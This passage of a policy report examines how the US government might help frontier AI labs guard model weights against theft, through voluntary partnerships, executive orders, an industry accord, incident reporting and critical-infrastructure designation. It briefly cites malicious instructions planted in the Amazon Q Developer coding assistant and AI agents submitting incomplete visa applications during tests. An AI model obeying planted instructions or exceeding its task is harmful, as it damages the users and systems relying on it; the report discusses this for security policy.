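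A warning from the NSA could help both the agency and a lab. Suppose the NSA sees data flowing from the lab's network to a server that a foreign intelligence service uses. It gives the lab the server's address, and the lab searches its logs and finds the infected computer. The lab sends back a copy of the malicious software, which the NSA can look for at other labs. The same software could go unnoticed for months at a lab that has stayed out of the partnership.

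The arrangement is voluntary for the government too. Agencies do not have to provide any of the listed forms of help, all of which depend on available funding, and they have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". A lab could hear from no agency, or from several that know little about each other's work.

NSPM-11 doesn't require agencies to announce the partnerships or name the companies that join, so a lab could refuse, or an agency could offer little, without the public finding out. Other kinds of cooperation are more visible but are weaker evidence that agencies and labs are working together on security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions agreements with eight AI companies in May, but those put the companies' models on classified military networks and didn't commit anyone to securing the labs. The September warning about distillation contained the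 sort of threat information NSPM-11 refers to, but any company could read it, whether or not it had joined a partnership.

### Testing a model is different from protecting it

The June 2 executive order is mostly about what models can do. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies use classified tests to measure how good a model is at hacking, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer helps the government choose. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement.

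Trump listed the theft of American intellectual property as a concern in the order, but he didn't direct anyone to secure a lab's weights. The order's safeguards against hackers and insiders apply to the access the government receives. The order also created a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which could help labs as it helps any other company that uses the software.

Testing a model shows how much damage a thief could do with it, but the likelihood of theft depends on the lab's security. A lab could keep a model that the NSA considers dangerous on a badly guarded network, and even a model that is poor at hacking can be worth stealing for its commercial value. Test results help in deciding which models need the strongest protection only if they arrive early enough.

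Voluntary partnerships may begin too late to prevent theft under the arrangement the White House presented to companies on August 4. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others attended the meeting, and that those present agreed to the framework. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, rather than early versions. If a lab trained a model for three months, used it internally for two and then submitted it for 30 days, the review would cover only the last of those six months, and a spy could have copied the model at any point in the first five.

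During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on access for the company's own employees. That would protect the reviewed copy well for a month, but it would protect any copies left on the lab's own network much less. The framework also appears to leave out models whose weights the developer plans to publish, and those weights need protection too if the developer is still deciding whether the model is safe to publish.

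### A promise that leaves out theft

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI) with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The one-page agreement has no legal force. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

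None of these commitments concerns the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets. They list cybersecurity as a risk to control, alongside biological and chemical threats, and the companies promise to stop their models from breaking into other systems. Some of these measures would also help against theft, because a control that stops an AI agent from leaving a test environment could stop it from taking files with it.

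The accord's omission of theft is a step back. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. In those commitments, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI promised to invest in safeguards against hackers and insiders to protect the weights of unreleased models. The same four companies signed the accord three years later, when their models were far more valuable to thieves.

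The accord also leaves each company a lot of freedom. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, which could include protection against theft. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

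### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report, or until February 1, 2027, if the count started that day. Jay Clayton chairs it. One of his three vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

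At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). It also set up committees on incident reporting, infrastructure protection and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable. Clayton said the members had agreed on a way to ensure the accord was carried out. That won't protect model weights unless the companies extend the accord to cover theft.

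Under its reported charter, the Force will examine whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Clayton said on October 17 that mandatory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He gave the example of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department during tests. A reporting rule written only for such cases would miss a stolen password or a suspicious employee, so the rule should also count attempts to steal from the lab as incidents.

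Clayton might also let the industry set up its own regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the best American example, FINRA, a private organization that the commission oversees. FINRA writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. But most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it by law. An AI industry body would be much weaker if labs could leave whenever they disliked a rule.

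The Justice Department announced a separate task force on November 5. It includes representatives from the FBI and the department's National Security Division, and it will coordinate investigations and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Better coordination could help in cases like those of Ding and Alfozan, though prosecutors usually act after someone has taken the secrets.

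### What voluntary help does well

Speed is the best argument for partnerships. The White House had a framework for reviewing models about two months after the June order, whereas it took 40 years and two huge blackouts for the electric grid to move from voluntary standards to enforceable ones. An agency can warn a lab about a spy without waiting for Congress to grant it new powers. It can also stop doing something that doesn't work, which is harder when the law requires it.

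The government can offer labs capabilities that, according to OpenAI's June 2026 paper *A blueprint for a federal framework*, no private firm can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defense. Someone at the lab may need a clearance to hear a classified warning in full, but a few cleared security managers would be enough. Agencies can also remove the secret source from a warning and pass on only what the lab needs.

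A lab is more likely to admit a weakness to an adviser than to an inspector who can fine it. That makes joint attack exercises more useful, because they work best when the lab lets the testers see everything and doesn't change its usual behavior for the test. But this trust depends on the officials involved. Anthropic may hesitate to show its weak points to a government whose Defense Department still calls it a supply-chain risk.

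NSPM-11 seems to anticipate part of this problem. An agency that ends a company's contracts under the memo can make an exception for sharing threat intelligence, so the company could lose its government business and still receive warnings. But the exceptions are temporary, so a company that depends on one has reason to keep officials happy.

### The lab that stays out

A voluntary program can miss the company that needs it most, because a lab with poor security has the most to hide from government testers and would have to spend the most to follow their advice. The accord was easy to stay out of. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Not signing doesn't mean their companies have poor security, but none of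 them had to explain the decision.

Suppose five labs have models of similar strength. Four of them each have a 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the fifth has a 30 percent chance. Suppose also that a partnership halves a lab's risk and that the thefts are independent.

| Who joins (invented figures) | Chance that at least one lab loses its weights in a year |
|---|---|
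| Nobody | 54% |
| The four more careful labs | 43% |
| Only the least secure lab | 44% |
| All five | 31% |

Getting the one weak lab to join reduces the risk almost as much as getting the other four to join. The table also assumes, in the voluntary approach's favor, that attackers don't turn to the weak lab when the others become harder to steal from. So the number of companies in a partnership is a poor measure of how well it protects the country's most advanced models.

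### Promises that expire

Companies and the government can both drop voluntary commitments. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, Biden told agencies to give AI developers timely counterintelligence information. Trump rescinded it less than 20 months later and replaced it with NSPM-11, which offers more kinds of help, but another president could cancel that just as quickly. This matters for joint research on secure chips or an isolated data center, which could take longer than a presidential term.

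### What outsiders can't see

The administration doesn't plan to publish the August framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy nonprofit in Washington, compared it to a rulebook that only the technology companies can read. On September 9, ARI and other groups asked Trump to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Smaller labs told Nolan they also worry that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

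Some of this secrecy is sensible. The NSA's sources and a lab's unrepaired weaknesses should stay secret. A foreign intelligence service could even use a list of members to learn which labs lack help, though a capable service can probably find that out anyway. The standard itself, the names of the labs that have met it and the date of their last test could all be public at little risk. Without them, Congress can't tell whether the partnerships are improving security.

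Critics also disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) is milder, describing the June order as formally voluntary but saying that it builds substantial machinery. Both could be right about testing, because a lab that wants government contracts may not feel free to withhold a model. Labs face less pressure to improve their own security, since the government can review a model without asking how well the lab guards it.

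### Why free help may not make a lab safer

Partnerships deal well with one of the four reasons labs may underinvest in security, the lack of defenses for sale. They also make it easier to share news of attacks, because an agency can pass on a warning without revealing which lab it came from. They do little about competition between labs, since a lab that slows down to follow an agency's advice still falls behind one that ignores it. And they don't make a lab pay for the harm a theft would do to other people.

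Free help can even replace the lab's own spending. In the earlier invented example, a firm that would lose $10 billion in a theft spent $1.15 billion on security and accepted a 5 percent risk. Suppose the government now vets its staff and guards its buildings, which halves the risk at every level of spending. The firm still spends until the last dollar saves it a dollar, which happens when

2pL = 1,

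where p is the remaining risk and L is the firm's own loss. The government's contribution doesn't appear in this condition, so the firm still settles for a 5 percent risk. It cuts its own security budget to about $0.80 billion, and the public has paid for its savings.

Intelligence warnings, by contrast, reduce the risk that private spending can't remove. If they cut that risk from three percentage points to one in the earlier example, the firm would spend as much as before and its total risk would fall from 8 percent to 6 percent. That is still far above the 1.5 percent that would then be best for society.

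The government could offer its help only to labs that met a high standard. But to reach the 1.5 percent level, the firm would have to spend another $1.15 billion, and its own expected losses would fall by only $650 million. It would refuse unless joining brought it at least $500 million in other benefits. Real labs differ from this example, and Anthropic has delayed training to improve its security without any such offer. Still, a program that asks for expensive measures has to offer companies more than the chance to hear from the NSA.

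### How to make the offer stronger

Agencies should start by publishing a standard. RAND's levels and the draft standard for SL5 provide most of the vocabulary, and NSPM-11 already directs agencies to write baseline security practices for the AI systems they use. The requirements could be public, with details about foreign attackers in a classified annex. NSPM-11 has such an annex, so the administration evidently considers this method workable.

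Independent auditors should then test labs against the standard. The accord already provides for outside auditors, so its signatories could ask them to test resistance to theft also, without waiting for a law. But companies shouldn't be able to shop around for the easiest auditor. California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, and a federal program could do something similar for security auditors.

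Protection from lawsuits could provide part of the missing benefit. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a legal defense against data breach lawsuits if they follow a recognized cybersecurity standard. Congress could offer labs a similar defense if they pass regular audits and report breaches promptly. The defense should not cover gross negligence, because complete immunity would give labs even less reason to prevent theft.

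The weakness of this reward is that labs may have little liability to begin with, because the harm from a stolen model is so hard to trace. A voluntary standard could increase that liability somewhat. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warns developers that the June framework could become a "standard of care", the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable company. If courts treated a security standard this way, a lab that ignored it would be more vulnerable to lawsuits and would have more reason to earn the legal defense.

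The most important addition is a date after which the standard becomes binding. The companies left this open in the accord, writing that "over time" it might make sense to turn their commitments into law. With no date and no definition of failure, a lab that delays faces no penalty. Congress could pass a law now that would subject any lab above a set threshold to government inspection and fines if it hasn't passed an audit by the deadline. A lab that passed would stay in the lighter, voluntary system as long as it kept passing.

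The penalty should fall on the individual lab rather than the whole industry. If one lab's failure triggered a mandate for everyone, the careful labs would have spent money without escaping regulation. Penalizing labs individually also solves the problem of weak labs staying out of the partnership, because staying out would lead straight to inspection.

Trump has resisted mandates, and he could veto such a law. But Democrats won majorities in the November elections, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Congress is also considering the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led framework. The bill includes risk management and outside evaluation, so its sponsors could add a security standard and a deadline. A good time to do so would be early February, when the Task Force's report is due.

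The law would need more than one deadline. A year might be enough for the SL3 measures, which labs have good reason to pay for anyway. An SL5 data center takes longer to build, and a lab that planned to miss a distant deadline could hide its plan for years. So Congress could set early checkpoints that an auditor can verify, such as a chosen site or a signed order for secure chips.

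## What would critical-infrastructure status change?

A president could designate AI as critical infrastructure without waiting for Congress to pass a security law. A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognizes 16 such sectors, including information technology, communications, the defense industrial base, energy, and water.

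A lab could have the same critical-infrastructure status as Lockheed Martin without any of Lockheed's security duties. Lockheed belongs to the defense industrial base, which is already a critical-infrastructure sector, but its duties to vet its staff and protect its networks come from its contracts and the NISPOM. Those duties would apply even if the sector had never been designated.

### What a sector receives

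Each sector has a lead agency, known as its Sector Risk Management Agency (SRMA). The Energy Department leads for energy and the Treasury for finance. CISA leads for eight sectors, including information technology. The lead agency works with companies on a plan for managing the sector's risks and passes on information about threats.

Much of the help that comes with critical-infrastructure status is free. According to CyberScoop, it includes cybersecurity software, tailored threat intelligence, and assistance with responding to attacks and staying in operation. A frontier lab can afford its own software, so it would probably benefit most from the threat intelligence.

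A 2024 national security memorandum, NSM-22, called for new critical-infrastructure sector plans every two years, but some plans are more than a decade old, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (Nextgov/FCW, *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise*). Warner introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require CISA to update them all within a year.

Designation by itself imposes few binding security standards. Nuclear plants and power companies must meet such standards because Congress passed separate laws. Chemical plants remained critical infrastructure after the legal authority for their federal security program expired in 2023, but the government could no longer enforce the program's standards.

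### A reporting duty that labs may face anyway

The most important duty tied to sector membership has not yet taken effect. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), certain companies will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. It was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) projects that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

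The draft CIRCIA rule may apply to labs even without a designation. It covers any company in the 16 sectors that isn't a small business, plus some smaller ones. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic sell software and are far too large to count as small businesses, so CISA could reasonably place them in the information technology sector. A new AI sector might complicate matters, because CIRCIA refers to the sectors in a 2013 presidential directive and lawyers could dispute whether it covers a seventeenth.

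The rule would cover stolen weights better than contractor rules do. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) explains that the draft counts a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, even if the data isn't critical infrastructure. A lab that detected the theft of its commercial weights would therefore have to report it. But the law concerns incidents that actually jeopardize information on computer systems, so it probably wouldn't cover a recorder hidden in a conference room or a failed break-in.

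Fein and colleagues note that CIRCIA also bars regulators from basing enforcement on the reports' contents and exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. Participants at CISA's public meetings in June warned, however, that storing the reports would put details of many companies' weaknesses in one place. In January 2024 an intruder got into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, although the agency found no evidence that the intruder took any data.

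### The case for an AI sector

The fullest argument for designation is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, which Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov wrote for the policy nonprofit in August 2026. They define the AI sector as everything whose primary purpose is developing, training, deploying or operating AI systems, and they divide it into four parts:

- "brains": models, weights, training methods and specialized software
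- "brawn": data centers and the hardware in them
- "building blocks": chip design, chip factories and their suppliers
- "benefit delivery": the platforms that bring models to customers

They also include outside infrastructure built specifically for AI, such as the fiber between AI data centers or a power plant on a data center's site. Under this definition, a frontier lab is a small part of a very large sector.

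Kelly and Maksimov want the president to designate the sector in a national security memorandum and give it a lead agency. That agency would develop security standards with companies, while the intelligence agencies would assess threats to AI and share what they could. The lead agency would also coordinate financing, faster permits and the use of the Defense Production Act to secure supplies and speed up construction. Using the act might worry Anthropic, since Hegseth threatened to invoke it to make the company supply Claude without limits.

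The study leaves the choice of lead agency open, but Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense. She pointed to its legal mission, its experience with eight other sectors, and its work on problems that affect several industries at once. She wants an agency that can coordinate across the whole government, because she expects AI to spread through finance, energy and public services.

Kelly and Maksimov ask Congress for measures that a president can't easily provide. Congress would direct CISA to set up a task force that audits the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centers and works with companies on enforceable standards. It would also fund research grants through DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to create a market for affordable security technology. The enforceable standards would do more to stop a thief than the designation would. But the standards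 focus on data centers, so they could miss the offices where researchers discuss algorithmic secrets.

### CISA's four tests

In a 2021 defense law, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to review the list of critical-infrastructure sectors. In response, CISA proposed four tests for adding a sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that AI passes all four. Frontier labs do well on two and less well on the other two.

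A sector must first be a collection of assets, systems or networks that provide common functions. Frontier labs meet this test easily, because they all train general-purpose models and sell access to them. The study's wider sector is much less coherent. Its members face different threats, such as contaminated chemicals at a chip factory and stolen files at a lab, and several existing sectors already cover some of its four parts. The phrase "primary purpose" also fits Anthropic better than Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

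The second test is whether disruption would be debilitating. Kelly and Maksimov cite a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI applications several times a week or daily, and a 2025 survey in which 51 percent of professional programmers used AI tools every day. But people can use a tool often without depending on it. When the June export order cut off Anthropic's two most advanced models for less than three weeks, customers could switch to older or rival models, and the country didn't suffer anything like a blackout.

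A corrupted model could do more damage than an unavailable one, because its users might not notice. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The affected extension had 964,000 installations, and according to the study, only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. If many companies build on the same few models, one compromise could also reach all of them at once. So AI probably doesn't pass this test yet for most outages, but the case for hidden sabotage is good and will get stronger as businesses rely more on AI agents.

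The third test is whether existing rules leave sector-wide risks unmanaged. They clearly do for the theft of weights. The contractor rulebook covers little of what a lab owns, and the government's partnerships with labs are voluntary. Closing this gap would take a binding standard, which designation wouldn't create without a further law. The gap is smaller for the rest of the proposed sector, since power lines and communications networks already have lead agencies.

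Finally, the sector must benefit from coordination. Labs would, because one lab's warning about a fake job applicant can help the others. There are few enough labs that their security chiefs could meet around one table. But an industry can coordinate without being designated critical infrastructure. The space industry runs its own threat-sharing center, which opened a watch center in Colorado Springs in 2023 to monitor threats to space systems, according to congressional testimony by its representative, Visner (2026).

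### Why space and biotechnology missed out

Two other industries have already been candidates for the critical-infrastructure list. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that continues the work of a commission created by Congress, recommended adding a space sector. It argued that adversaries had attacked and spied on space systems, that other sectors depended on these systems, that they had unusual technical features, and that much of their ground equipment was abroad. CISA had also proposed evaluating both space and the bioeconomy, which covers industries based on biotechnology.

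President Biden did not add space or the bioeconomy as a critical-infrastructure sector when he signed NSM-22 in April 2024. Senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one didn't make sense. They thought the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector", a phrase quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Kelly and Maksimov think neither objection applies to AI. They argue that space already had regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, while no agency has comparable authority over AI. They also argue that data poisoning, weight theft, distillation and reliance on a few models have no parallel in other sectors.

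Kelly and Maksimov's answer on space doesn't address the officials' objection that space was spread across many sectors. They insist that AI is too, and the more examples they give of its use in banks, hospitals and power grids, the easier it is to reply that the regulators of those sectors should deal with it.

The claim that AI labs face unusual threats is partly right. Foreign spies steal secrets from many industries, but someone who steals the plans for a jet engine still has to build it, whereas stolen model weights work as soon as the thief has enough chips. Distillation also has no close equivalent in other industries. Reliance on a few suppliers is much more common. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

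These differences support special treatment for labs. They don't show that chip factories and fiber cables belong in the same sector.

### Doubts about turf and uneven sectors

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, and Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expect frontier AI to gain critical-infrastructure status eventually but have doubts about how it would work. Hayden, now at the contractor General Dynamics Information Technology, predicts that agencies will fight over the lead role. He says the need for the whole government to agree on one agency made the effort to create a space sector very difficult. The Commerce and Treasury Departments have taken bigger roles in AI policy under Trump, and the Super Intelligence Force adds another center of power.

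Kolasky worries that membership means very different things in different sectors. He told CyberScoop that if the government just adds AI as a sector and has it work like the others, it will be copying 16 sectors that are "all over the place". The decade-old plans that Warner wants to replace are evidence for his view. A new AI sector could end up with a document that nobody reads, or with an active lead agency and monthly warnings about spies.

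CISA may not want responsibility for AI labs. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that AI is "generated and derived from" what critical infrastructure provides, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He thought the communications networks and data centers behind AI were probably critical, but he is moving the agency away from broad sectors and toward the particular systems that adversaries are most likely to attack. CISA also has little experience catching human spies, which is the FBI's work. It could pass a lab's suspicions about an employee to the FBI, but the lab would do better to call the FBI directly.

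### A seat on a council

On July 1, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which could include labs even if the government doesn't create a new sector for them. It replaced a system of industry councils that the department had shut down in March 2025, leaving companies without a formal framework for this kind of coordination for more than a year (FDD, *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track*, 2026).

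ANCHOR-CI has councils for existing sectors, for problems that cut across sectors, for particular industries, and for regions. Companies and officials can meet in private because the program is exempt from the law that opens federal advisory committees to the public, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. The program will run for two years unless the homeland security secretary extends it.

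Hayden says the program lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee describes the director's power more narrowly, as approving and removing members of the sector councils, which used to set their own membership rules. By either account, CISA could invite Anthropic's security chief to join the information technology council, or create a cross-sector council on AI threats, without waiting for the president.

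A seat on one of the councils would give a lab contacts and a place to ask questions, but no security duties. The councils only advise the government, and the founding notice leaves most rules on membership and procedure to later bylaws, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*.

Labs also have a reason to say little at the meetings. HIPAA Journal reports that the new program dropped a liability protection that had let executives discuss incidents together without antitrust or regulatory risk. AI companies already face lawsuits over alleged coordination, so their lawyers may advise caution.

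### Keeping services running or keeping secrets

Critical-infrastructure policy grew out of fears about blackouts, poisoned water and stalled trains, so its main aim is to keep services running and restore them quickly. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense* reports that when Andersen described CISA's plans in May, he said the goal was to make sure that organizations could recover, not to prevent every incident. That goal makes sense for a water company, but a lab can't get its weights back once they are in Beijing, and its customers may never notice any interruption from the theft.

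The legal definition of critical infrastructure also fits model theft poorly, since it depends on the "incapacity or destruction" of an asset, and copying a model causes neither. Even if a thief used the model to attack a power grid, the debilitating loss would be the grid's, and the grid already has its own critical-infrastructure sector.

Some of the best evidence from Americans for Responsible Innovation also concerns disruption. Kelly and Maksimov warn that large transformers can take months or years to replace, that most AI data centers have only short-term backup power, and that losing 0.1% of the data packets sent between chips can stall a training run. The Iranian attacks on data centers in the Gulf make this concern more urgent. These are good reasons to protect electricity and cables, but doing so would not stop an engineer from copying files.

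The two goals can conflict, because each extra copy of a model makes it harder to destroy but easier to steal. In the earlier example, going from one American site to three raised the yearly risk of theft from 1 percent to about 3 percent. If each site also has a 5 percent chance of being knocked out that year, independently of the others, the same change cuts the chance of losing every site from 5 percent to about one in 8,000. An agency that judged a lab only by its reliability would tell it to make more copies.

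Some measures serve both goals. CISA has been helping infrastructure companies plan how to cut systems off from outside networks while keeping them running. A lab that could isolate its weights this way would be harder to steal from and harder to shut down. Checks for altered weights or poisoned training data also fit the infrastructure approach well, because a model that gives corrupted answers is failing as a service.

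### A whole sector or a short list?

CISA has recently started choosing individual companies for talks on strengthening their systems. It had picked about 100 by November, according to Starks (2026) in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*. A group of government agencies first identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, or national security. CISA then compared them with five to six years of intelligence on what foreign hackers seemed to value, and chose the companies that appeared in both.

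A frontier lab would almost certainly be on the second list, but it might not be on the first if officials thought the country could manage without its product for a few weeks. This method overlooks companies that are valuable for their secrets rather than their services. CISA could correct that by adding a third question about how much harm someone could do with what the company holds.

NSM-22 also provided for a list of systemically important entities, companies whose disruption could cause harm across the country. Federal agencies use the list to decide whom to help first. Kelly and Maksimov want the government to identify such companies within an AI sector, but it could add a few labs to the list without creating such a sector. It would need to change the list's criteria, because they are also based on disruption. An earlier version of the list, under a 2013 executive order, excluded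 consumer technology services.

The government could also make frontier AI a subsector of an existing sector, as the Department of Homeland Security did with election systems in January 2017, when it placed them under government facilities. That change gave state and local officials federal help but no federal security duties, and it didn't require a seventeenth sector. A frontier AI subsector of information technology would come under CISA automatically, which would avoid much of the turf war that Hayden predicts.

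| Option | Whom it would cover | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI sector | Labs, data centers, chipmakers and delivery platforms | Covers shared risks, such as power and chips | Slow to agree on, and labs are a small part of it |
| Subsector of information technology | Frontier labs and perhaps their data centers | Already has a lead agency | CISA isn't a counterintelligence agency |
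| List of systemically important companies | A few leading labs | Puts them first in line for help | Current criteria are about disruption |
| Seat on an ANCHOR-CI council | Labs that CISA approves | Could happen quickly | Only advisory |

None of these options would by itself require a lab to protect its weights, but a short list would be the easiest for Congress to build on. Congress could require the listed labs to meet a security standard and pass outside audits without imposing the same rules on every chip supplier. Banking has a similar arrangement. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks have to hold more capital and pass stress tests because a failure could damage the whole economy.

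A list of designated labs would need clear criteria and a right of appeal. The insurer MetLife sued over its designation as systemically important, and a federal judge overturned it in 2016, partly because regulators had not considered the cost to the company. A lab facing expensive duties would probably sue too. The government should review the list at least once a year, because a small company can quickly become a frontier lab.
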